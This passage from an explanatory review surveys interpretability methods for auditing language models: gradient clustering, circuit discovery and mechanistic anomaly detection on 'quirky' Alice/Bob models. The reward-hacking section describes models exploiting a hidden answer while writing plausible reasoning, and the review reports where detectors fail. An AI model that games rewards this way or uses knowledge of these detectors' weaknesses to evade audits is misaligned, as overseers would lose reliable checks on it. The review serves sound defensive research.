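where φ measures something local to that head and ℓ is the loss on one token. Each token thus gets a list of numbers, one per head, that records which heads vary along with its loss. Gordon and colleagues did this for 780,000 tokens in context, using Pythia-14M, and found 510 clusters.

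Asterisks used for multiplication fell into different clusters from asterisks used to format text, and opening brackets in "f(x)" were separate from those in a list of options such as "(a)". Another cluster contained different words, "will", "must", "should" and "would", after a subject. The inputs therefore weren't grouped by output token alone, but they might still have been grouped by topic, because multiplication signs and formatting marks appear in different kinds of text.

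The researchers checked a random sample of 30 clusters by reading them, and most had a single theme covering over 90% of their members. Of the 510 clusters, 259 also matched sparse-autoencoder features from a larger Pythia model. This agreement is some evidence that the clusters are real, although both methods could be picking up the same surface patterns. Clustering found only 241 to 358 clusters in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Gordon and colleagues think sampling may be harder in larger models, and note that nobody has shown their clustering method works at frontier scale.

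### Inputs that use several mechanisms

The zero-covariance result assumes that mechanisms share no weights, and Adam and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may not work this way. If two mechanisms do share weights, inputs that the model handles differently can have similar gradients. One input can also use several mechanisms, as picture B does. Its gradient (2, 1) is 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), so describing it by these two directions keeps information that a single cluster label omits.

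Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, learn such directions from the gradients themselves. For each input, they take the gradient of the difference between the model's output and its output on another, randomly chosen input. They then train two matrices to rebuild every gradient g from a few shared directions:

ĝ = V_out · top-k(V_in · g)

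where top-k keeps only the largest entries. Training minimises ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖.

They tested the method on a toy network that represents five features with only two hidden units, which forces the features to interfere. The method found one direction for each feature, with a reconstruction error of 19%. Moving the weights along a direction mainly changed the outputs for that direction's feature. QDG has no causal test of this kind, but the researchers already knew the toy network's mechanisms. They describe their results on real models as preliminary.

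*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks at how losses change while a model trains. Examples that need the same skill should improve together when the model learns it, but loss curves alone can hide the difference between two skills. Suppose one training step moves two weights by (1, 1), and the loss gradients for two tokens are (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Both losses fall by 2, so their curves look the same, even though the first token's improvement came entirely from the first weight and the second token's entirely from the second weight.

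Their method, POLCA, records the two contributions separately. It uses directions in which the training loss curves most sharply, taken from the Hessian at regular points in training. For a direction b, the change in the loss on example x between steps t and t + 1 is approximately

⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ · ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩ + a correction for curvature

where θₜ is the list of weights at step t and the angle brackets are dot products. POLCA adds these changes up over training and clusters the resulting curves for each direction separately, so one token can belong to several groups.

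Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that adds three-digit numbers. They tracked the loss on 5,000 output digits, some of which need a carry from the column to their right. Clustering the plain loss curves separated the digits by position but not by whether they needed a carry. In the purest cluster, 51.4% of the digits needed one, close to the rates expected for random numbers, which are 45% in the tens column and 49.5% in the hundreds column. With POLCA, 97.3% of the digits in the purest cluster needed a carry. An earlier method that splits the change in loss by individual weights instead of chosen directions reached 79.2%.

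POLCA clusters the data once per direction, so it has more chances to produce one pure cluster by luck. Luck probably doesn't fully explain the result, because a cluster for its second direction was already 90% carries. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the clusters followed grammatical patterns, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. These patterns are harder to connect to a mechanism.

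An auditor would need checkpoints saved throughout training, and the addition experiment measured losses every 20 steps. The clusters also describe how the model learnt, not necessarily how it works after training. A model that learnt carrying as a separate skill may have merged it with ordinary addition by the end, and Kangaslahti and colleagues didn't intervene on the finished model to check.

### Grouping reward hacking by gradient

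In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) apply gradient clustering to reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. The model's written reasoning may look sound either way. In their mathematics task, for example, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and a model could copy the answer while writing a plausible solution.

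Their method, GRIFT, works as follows.

1. Choose the five layers whose representations differ most from those of the layer before.
2. Attach a small set of extra weights to each, and compute the gradient of the loss on the model's own response with respect to them.
3. Compress the gradient to 1,024 numbers with a fixed random matrix, and scale it to length 1.
4. Split the responses into two clusters with k-means.
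5. Have an expert read the 16 most central responses in each cluster and decide which cluster contains the hacks. Wang and colleagues used a strong language model as the expert.

The second step uses the model's own response, so right and wrong answers don't produce the opposite gradients that would otherwise separate the mallard from the sparrow.

For mathematics and a similar programming task, the researchers checked the groups causally by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and running the model again. If the answer was no longer correct, they counted the original response as a hack. The table gives F1 scores on the mathematics task, which combine the share of flagged responses that belong to the target class with the share of the target class that the method flags. The columns to the right of GRIFT apply the same clustering to other signals.

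| Training step | GRIFT | Text embeddings | Hidden representations from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

A language model that read the reasoning scored at most 0.43 in the early steps. TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see whether the model can already give the answer, scored 0.53. Gradients therefore carried information that was harder to extract from the text or the hidden representations. On the programming task, GRIFT scored about 0.8, compared with 0.6 for TRACE and 0.1 for the language model.

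By step 20, 92% of the responses to the mathematics problems were hacks. K-means tends to make clusters of similar size, so it split the hacks between the two clusters and GRIFT's score fell sharply. F1 is also hard to interpret when one class dominates. On the programming task, 81% of responses were hacks by step 300, and if hacks are the class to detect, flagging every response would have given an F1 of 0.90.

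The composition of the clusters is more useful to an auditor. At step 10 of the mathematics task, 82% of the responses in the "honest" cluster and 34% of those in the "hacking" cluster passed the test with the wrong hint. On the programming task, only 55% to 59% of the honest cluster passed, compared with about 9% of the other. The language model that labelled the clusters judged 94% to 100% of its sample from the honest cluster genuine. Central examples may be purer than the rest, but anyone who trusted the label would have accepted a programming cluster in which more than 40% of the responses were hacks.

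The fixed number of clusters was also a problem. On multiple-choice logic questions, where the loophole was guessing, a third cluster appeared during training and GRIFT's score fell from 0.83 to 0.77. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5's labels of the reasoning as ground truth here, so this result is weaker evidence about mechanisms than the tests with wrong hints.

Hacks and honest responses had similar lengths, so length doesn't explain the clusters. Difficulty might partly explain them, because a model gains more from using the hint on problems it can't solve. Comparing hacked and honest responses to equally hard problems would help test this. For now, GRIFT looks more useful for choosing which responses to retest than for labelling each one.

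### The cost of gradients

QDG compared 10,000 gradients of about 19 million numbers each, 190 billion in total, for a model that was very small by 2023 standards. The loss kernel doesn't require storing gradients, but computing it for 10,000 ImageNet images still took three hours on four A100 GPUs.

GRIFT's random compression reduces 10,000 gradients to about 10 million numbers, but each gradient still has to be computed first. Wang and colleagues report an average of 2.82 minutes per response with five layers, 10.2 minutes with extra weights in every layer, and two hours with the full gradient. At 2.82 minutes each, 10,000 responses would take almost 20 days if processed one after another. On the logic questions, the five-layer version was also more accurate than the one with every layer, but it may have more trouble distinguishing two mechanisms that differ mainly in the skipped layers.

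## Grouping inputs by the circuit that handles them

A circuit shows how information travels between the parts of the network, whereas gradients only show which weights matter for an input. If an auditor could find the circuit behind each answer, inputs that share a circuit would be good candidates for a mechanism group. But researchers have mostly looked for one circuit per task, which assumes that the model handles every example of the task in the same way.

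### How researchers find a circuit

A language model consists mainly of attention heads and MLP blocks (small networks that process each position in the text separately). Each component takes the sum of earlier components' outputs as input and adds its own output to that sum. An *edge* is the connection from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has 32,491 edges, and Llama-3.1-8B has about a million.

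Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual workflow.

1. Collect prompts for one task. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
2. Pair each prompt with a corrupted version, here with a random name in place of the second "John".
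3. Score each edge e on each prompt x by how much the output changes when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
4. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
5. Keep the highest-scoring edges, using as few as will reproduce most of the model's behaviour (usually at least 80%).

Measured directly, the third step takes a separate run for every edge, so researchers usually estimate the scores from gradients. In edge attribution patching (EAP),

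s(e; x) ≈ (a′ − a) · g

where a is the value the edge carries on the original prompt, a′ is its value on the corrupted prompt, and g is the gradient of the output measure with respect to that value. A more reliable version, EAP-IG, averages g over several points between the two prompts.

The fifth step needs a measure of faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit retains when everything else is ablated:

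f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to a wrong one. G is the full model, C is the model with every edge outside the circuit corrupted, and ∅ is the model with all edges corrupted. If m is 5 for the full model, −1 with all edges corrupted and 3.8 for the circuit, faithfulness is 4.8/6 = 0.8. The score exceeds 1 if the circuit does better than the full model and is negative if the circuit does worse than the model with all edges corrupted.

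The averaging in the fourth step hides differences between inputs. In the toy program, only check A matters for the number 8 and only check B matters for 101. Each check's average score over the two inputs is half its full value, so the circuit keeps both. That circuit is perfectly faithful on both inputs, but its faithfulness score doesn't show that only one check is needed for each input.

Averaging can miss rare mechanisms entirely. If only one input in a hundred depends on B, B's average score is a hundredth of its full value, and B may be left out. Rai and colleagues also note that averaging may recover such mechanisms only in part. This is a serious weakness for an audit, because the auditor may be looking for a rare mechanism.

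### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in real models by mixing prompts from tasks that a model handles differently. The tasks included simple addition and entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. For each dataset of 600 prompts, they found a circuit with EAP-IG, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested it on new prompts from both tasks. These are the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

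| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the mixed circuit works on both. The mixed circuit seems to combine two mechanisms. Of its edges, 15% are shared with only the arithmetic circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit and 28% with both, while 2% are in neither. Someone who saw only the last row could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for everything in the dataset.

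The same thing happened, to varying degrees, in all ten combinations of model and task pair tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine tested with the cruder EAP. In one of the exceptions, the mixed circuit was faithful to arithmetic (0.71) but not to entity binding (0.08), so mixing doesn't always produce a circuit that covers both tasks. When it does, the faithfulness score doesn't reveal the mixing.

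### Variants of the same task

An auditor is more likely to have prompts that all look like one task. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, arithmetic, and sequence completion, where the model continues a repeating list. The variants differed in wording, in complexity or in the kind of names they used. For two variants i and j, they measured how much worse i's circuit did on j's prompts than j's own circuit:

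shortfall(i → j) = f(circuit j on prompts j) − f(circuit i on prompts j)

A transfer counted as failed if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test prompts, which was estimated by resampling each test set 2,000 times. The table shows the results for 136 pairs across GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Task | Transfer works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
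|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence of different mechanisms within a task. Three of them, one from each of the three models, come from replacing names such as "Mary" with labels such as "Person X". On GPT-2, the circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the prompts with labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit for labels. On the prompts with names, the circuit for labels had 0.60 and the circuit for names had 0.73. Three more pairs differ in the position of the object in an entity-binding list, and one side of each pair has the object in the last of eight positions.

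Some of these failures barely exceed the threshold. On Qwen, the circuit for the eighth position fell short on the fourth by 5.9 percentage points, against a threshold of 5.3. The threshold accounts only for the choice of test prompts. Finding both circuits again from new prompts would add more variation, and a narrow failure might then no longer count as a failure.

The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. The toy program shows that a one-way result can also occur when one of the groups is itself a mixture. A circuit found on 8 and 101 together contains both checks and works on 8, but a circuit found on 8 alone fails on 101.

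### Clustering the edge scores

Rai and colleagues' remedy, Data-driven Circuit Discovery, groups the prompts before averaging. The framework can use any grouping method. The version they tested, DCD-Cluster, groups prompts by their individual edge scores.

1. Score every edge on every prompt, with no averaging.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. This turns the prompt into a long list of ones and zeros.
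3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the lists vary most.
4. Cluster the prompts with k-means. To choose the number of clusters, compare how tight they are with the clusters that k-means finds in random data.
5. Find a circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task, and its circuit generally worked on that task and failed on the others. The researchers also split the same prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group. These random groups contained both tasks, and their circuits worked about equally well on all the prompts.

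This is a fairly easy test, because addition problems and sentences about Mary and John look nothing alike. Sorting the prompts by their wording would probably have given the same groups.

The results were weaker within a single task, where prompts are more alike. The automatic rule typically returned about ten clusters on tasks with two or three variants, so the researchers had to supply the number. With the number supplied, the clusters matched the variants well for the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. All the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment.

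They then tested the circuits found from the clusters on different prompts. In four of the seven pairs, the circuits clearly worked, with different circuits covering different variants, and a fifth pair showed a weaker version of this pattern. However, the random groups also produced a boundary between the variants in two of the seven pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

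The random groups are needed as a baseline to tell whether the patterns in four or five of the seven pairs came from the clustering. Circuits found on different prompts will differ somewhat by chance, and some prompts may be easier for any circuit to handle, so a table of faithfulness scores can have visible blocks even when the grouping is meaningless.

Clean clusters also don't guarantee different mechanisms. In Llama, 199 of the 200 sequence-completion prompts in one cluster had the simplest repeating pattern, but every pair of sequence-completion variants transferred in both directions. DCD-Cluster had separated the prompts almost perfectly by a difference that, according to the transfer test, didn't matter to the computation.

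### Different circuits that compute the same thing

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands, or from a control mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they made three separate datasets, or draws. They then found a circuit for each dataset in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

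They used a method called ACDC, which goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a set threshold. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. The circuits for rare words were also larger in most models. This evidence alone would suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

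The researchers then tested what the extra edges do. They started with the edges that appear in all five conditions, added the edges found only in one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on each band. If those edges belonged to a mechanism for rare words, they should improve accuracy mainly on rare words.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
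|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Each band's edges helped almost as much on the other bands as on their own. A random set of the same size added at most 2.8 points, so the gain didn't come simply from having more edges. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70M parameters.

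Repeating the search showed that the edges in a single circuit are unreliable. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three of its circuits. Across the models, however, a circuit was about as accurate on test prompts from another draw as on those from its own, with an average accuracy ratio between 0.990 and 1.017.

Bayat Makou and colleagues think this happens because models contain redundant pathways. In the toy program, a circuit with only check A gives the right output for 200, and so does a circuit with only check B, so both are perfectly faithful even though they share nothing. A method that removes one edge at a time has to keep one of the two, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports an example from a real model, in which two subgraphs both had perfect accuracy on IOI but shared only 4.1%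 of their edges.

A finding of no difference is only convincing if the test can detect a difference when there is one. The researchers therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determined whether the model should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. Seven models learnt both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged the copying and left the recall intact, while removing MLP blocks did the reverse. This confirmed, before anyone looked for circuits, that these six models used different parts for the two rules.

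In these six models, the same tests did find two mechanisms. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. A circuit tested on the wrong rule chose the right answer over the other rule's answer 57.7% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

This control makes the main result much more credible, but it is an extreme case because one rule is mostly in the attention heads and the other is mostly in the MLP blocks. Two mechanisms in a large language model may share most of their parts. The researchers acknowledge that success on this control doesn't show that the tests would detect mechanisms that arise naturally in pretrained models.

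Circuits also had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own bands, which was statistically significant in all five models. The advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the removed activity with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts. This is only weak evidence against a real advantage, because the zeros also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the band-specific edges again transferred well, and only one of the five models had a significant advantage on a circuit's own band.

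These findings are compatible with the seven pairs that Rai and colleagues found, because a word's rarity has little to do with how to copy it, whereas a model might well treat "Mary" and "Person X" differently. But the frequency experiment gives another reason for caution about one-way transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues gave all their circuits the same share of edges, so size can't explain their 86 one-way pairs. Still, the same share may be enough for one variant and too little for another.

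### The choice of parts to compare

The circuits described so far consist of edges between whole attention heads and MLP blocks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, using five language models and six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of parts with the highest scores as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains the parts that appear in at least half of these. They then measured two properties. *Consistency* is how much of a typical prompt's circuit the task's circuit covers:

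reuse = (1/n) · Σᵢ |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

*Specificity* is how much more a task's accuracy drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed, with the second drop averaged over the other five tasks.

| Parts | Reuse, EAP-IG | Reuse, RelP | Specificity gap, EAP-IG | Specificity gap, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
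| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

RelP is a scoring method that replaces the gradient with a signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind SpRAy's heatmaps.

When circuits are made up of whole components, prompts from the same task have very similar circuits, but so do prompts from unrelated tasks. Removing the circuit for addition damages performance on another task about as much as removing that task's own circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that every task needs. Finding the same components in the circuits of all the prompts in an audit would therefore be poor evidence that the model handled them by one mechanism.

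Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but hardly any neurons recur from one prompt to the next. This could be because single-neuron scores are noisy or many neurons are interchangeable, or because each task contains many mechanism groups, each with its own neurons. Li and Subramani didn't cluster the prompts within a task, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. They also tried sparse autoencoder features in one model, Gemma-2-2B, and found them about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

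The scoring method matters at least as much as the choice of parts. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Switching methods therefore changed the circuit more than switching tasks, such as from science questions to addition. At least one of the methods must be giving a very incomplete picture of what the model does, so it would be worth checking that two methods agree before relying on the groups.

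### Different signals through the same parts

The same edge can also carry different information for different inputs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that finds a separate circuit for each prompt and records what each edge carries.

An attention head decides how much one position d should attend to another position s by computing a score from their embeddings, x_d and x_s. The head's weights define a matrix Ω, and a standard decomposition splits the score into separate channels:

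score = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) · σₖ · (vₖ · x_s)

Each channel k has a direction uₖ for the attending position, a direction vₖ for the position it attends to, and a strength σₖ. Because x_d is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, ACC++ can calculate how much each component contributes through each channel. It removes the largest contributions, one at a time, until the head no longer attends to that position. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. ACC++ then repeats the process for the attention heads that produced those signals, working back towards the input. It needs only one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted prompts.

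Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts that the models completed correctly and clustered them by how many signals their circuits shared. In GPT-2 Small, the prompts split cleanly into two clusters by which name came first. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters by wording. The prompts came from the same templates in both models, so the mechanism groups depended on the model.

The same head copied the name to the output in both of GPT-2's clusters, but it received very different signals in each. When the recipient's name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. This can't work when the recipient comes first, and in those cases the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

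Rai and colleagues' results on GPT-2 partly agree. DCD-Cluster also roughly separated the two name orders, but the circuits transferred in only one direction. The circuit for recipient-second prompts had a faithfulness of 0.55 on recipient-first prompts, close to the 0.59 of those prompts' own circuit. The recipient-first circuit scored 0.52 on recipient-second prompts, whose own circuit scored 0.85. A circuit made of edges keeps whatever signals pass along them, so it can transfer even if the signals differ between the two groups. Successful transfer is therefore weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it might seem. Bayat Makou and colleagues say they didn't test for differences inside a component.

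The signals need more testing too. Franco and colleagues found that removing sets of signals often affected how well the model did the task, but they didn't try swapping the signals of one cluster into prompts from the other. Their descriptions of the signals, written by a language model, passed a statistical check for 63% of signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to send a signal, so part of each circuit is missing.

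Someone also has to decide how different the signals must be for prompts to count as separate groups, because clustering doesn't determine this. When Franco and colleagues traced IOI in four languages, the prompts clustered first by name order and then by language. An auditor might reasonably treat French and Spanish prompts as one group if they differ only in the signals for recognising words.

### Testing for a difference in computation

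Suppose clustering has divided a model's correct answers into two groups, and the auditor has found a circuit for each. Several tests can help show whether the two circuits differ in more than how their components are connected.

The least compute-intensive first step is to find each circuit again from new examples of the same group. If two circuits for one group differ as much as circuits for different groups, the difference between groups isn't evidence that the model handles them differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search at least three times, or five for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping only the edges that appear in most of the repetitions. Even this can take a lot of compute, since their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours for models that are tiny by current standards.

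The auditor can then test each circuit on the other group. The test should keep only the edges in the circuit and corrupt all the others. Many researchers instead keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, which could make almost any two circuits look interchangeable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept these extra connections while testing the edges common to all five conditions, measured accuracy rose by 22 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model.

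Failure in both directions is good evidence of different computations if it is clearly larger than the variation between repeated circuits and random groups of the same size don't also produce it. Of the studies here, only the one by Rai and colleagues compared its results with random groups, and the comparison changed the conclusion for most of their pairs.

If the circuits do transfer, the auditor can look for finer differences with an interchange intervention, which patches the model's internal state at one layer by copying it from one input's run into another's. If the rest of the model can use the copied state as it would its own, the answer should change to the one for the input the state came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried this with prompts from different frequency bands. In the models with more than 70M parameters, the answer matched the copied state at least 94% of the time,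 and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

The layer matters a great deal in this test. The reported results are for the layer where copying worked best, which was layer 23 of 24 in one model and 11 of 12 in another. By then the state may already contain the finished answer. In the toy program, copying the final 1 from the run on 8 into a run on 7 would also change the output, but it would not show which check produced the 1. A more informative test would copy the state from the point where the two mechanisms are supposed to differ. For GPT-2's two IOI clusters, that would mean swapping the signals that reach the name-copying head.

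All of these tests compare groups, but an auditor also needs to assign individual inputs to groups. One option is to run every group's circuit on an input and choose the group whose circuit is most faithful. This would work for 8 and 101, but not for 200, because both circuits would score perfectly on it. Rai and colleagues used this method only to check that their circuits together covered the data, and they regard assigning new examples to groups as an open problem.

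## Comparing each output with trusted examples

An auditor may often need to know only whether the model reached a particular output in its usual way, which is a narrower problem than sorting every input by mechanism. In 2022, Paul Christiano proposed this problem, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when nobody can trust its answers.) The auditor starts with a set of trusted examples and flags any new output that the model seems to produce differently from its outputs on those examples. Nobody has to list the abnormal mechanisms in advance, or even understand the normal one.

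### The normal reason for an output

In Christiano's version of the camera example, the model predicts pictures of a vault. In the trusted set, a diamond always appears on camera because it is in the vault. In a new input, a robber replaces the diamond with a perfect fake between two frames. The model still predicts the same pictures, but the usual reason for them, a stable object reflecting light, no longer applies.

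More formally, let f(x) be a number that describes the model's output, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input x*, the auditor wants to know how much of

f(x*) − E[f]

the normal causes explain. If the average is 0.6, the new value is 1.0 and the normal causes account for 0.3 of the difference, then the output is three-quarters normal by this measure. An answer by degrees suits cases like the number 200 in the toy program.

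Ordinary outlier detection looks for unusual inputs, rather than inputs that the model handles by an unusual mechanism. A classifier may still recognise a gull by its bill in an unusual picture, such as one taken indoors, while an ordinary-looking picture of a duck on a lake might contain a small mark that triggers a separate mechanism. Christiano wanted to distinguish such cases using a formal explanation of how the model's weights produce its behaviour on the trusted set. ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" in 2022, so experimenters have used statistical substitutes. They measure some property of the model's runs on trusted examples and flag new runs where the measurement is very different.

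### Alice and Bob

To test a detector, researchers need a model with two known ways of answering. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 such models by training each of eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each model learns to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob.

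| Question | Bob's rule |
|---|---|
| Is this sum correct? | Is the result equal to the true sum with its first digit raised by one? |
| Is this city in the Northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude greater than 0? |
| Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? |
| Is this review positive? | Does it contain any of 2,000 positive words? |

Under the first rule, 12 + 14 = 36 is "true". Bob's rules often give the right answer as well. For example, Tokyo is north of the equator and east of Greenwich, so the model should answer "yes" for both Alice and Bob, presumably for different reasons.

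For their detector, Mallen and colleagues trained a probe on each layer, a simple classifier that reads the right answer from the model's activations. The outputs of all the probes on one question form a list x. They computed the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these lists over the trusted questions, and scored each new question by its Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how measurements normally vary together. Suppose two probes' outputs each have mean 0 and variance 1 on trusted questions, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second point is much more anomalous because the probes disagree there, and they nearly always agree on trusted questions.

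The trusted set contained only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset. The detector had to distinguish Bob's questions from Alice's in the hardest quarter. This imitates an auditor who can check easy answers but has to judge hard ones. With one standard kind of probe, AUROC averaged 0.94 over 11 datasets. It was 1.00 on four of the five arithmetic tasks and between 0.78 and 0.85 on three tasks where the models had not learnt to treat Alice and Bob very differently.

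### New names and harder questions

Every trusted prompt in the test contained the word "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", so a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing the new name. To prevent this, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. Four of the Alice-like names appeared in the trusted set. The test questions used the other twelve and twelve of the Bob-like names, so every name in the test was new to the detector.

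An *online* detector evaluates each output using only the trusted set. An *offline* detector also uses the whole batch of unlabelled test outputs, which helps if the anomalies resemble one another. The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test examples vary most.

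This detector's average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. If the scores of normal and anomalous outputs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of normal outputs would catch about 69% of the anomalies in Mistral and 31% in Llama.

The results for online detectors show where the difference between the models comes from. For each task, the table gives the detectors' average and best AUROC.

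| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City population | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Review sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
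| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

On Llama, the five arithmetic tasks average 0.92 and the other five average 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The "best" columns are optimistic for an auditor, who would need to know which outputs are anomalous to choose the best detector.

Some of Llama's low scores come from the model or the data rather than the detectors. On the hard questions about science, hemispheres and sentence implication, Llama hadn't learnt to answer differently for Bob, so the detectors had nothing to find. The science dataset was also accidentally flawed, because nearly all its easy answers were "true" and nearly all its hard ones "false".

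That leaves population and sentiment, where Llama did learn Bob's rules but the best online detectors still reached only 0.58 and 0.74. The population dataset had a similar flip in its answers, although a detector still reached 0.99 on it with Mistral. Sentiment is therefore the clearest failure. In a progress report, EleutherAI, the research group that ran these experiments, concluded from Llama's results that a model can develop unusual behaviour that matters in practice without these methods reliably detecting it. The group therefore gave the work a lower priority.

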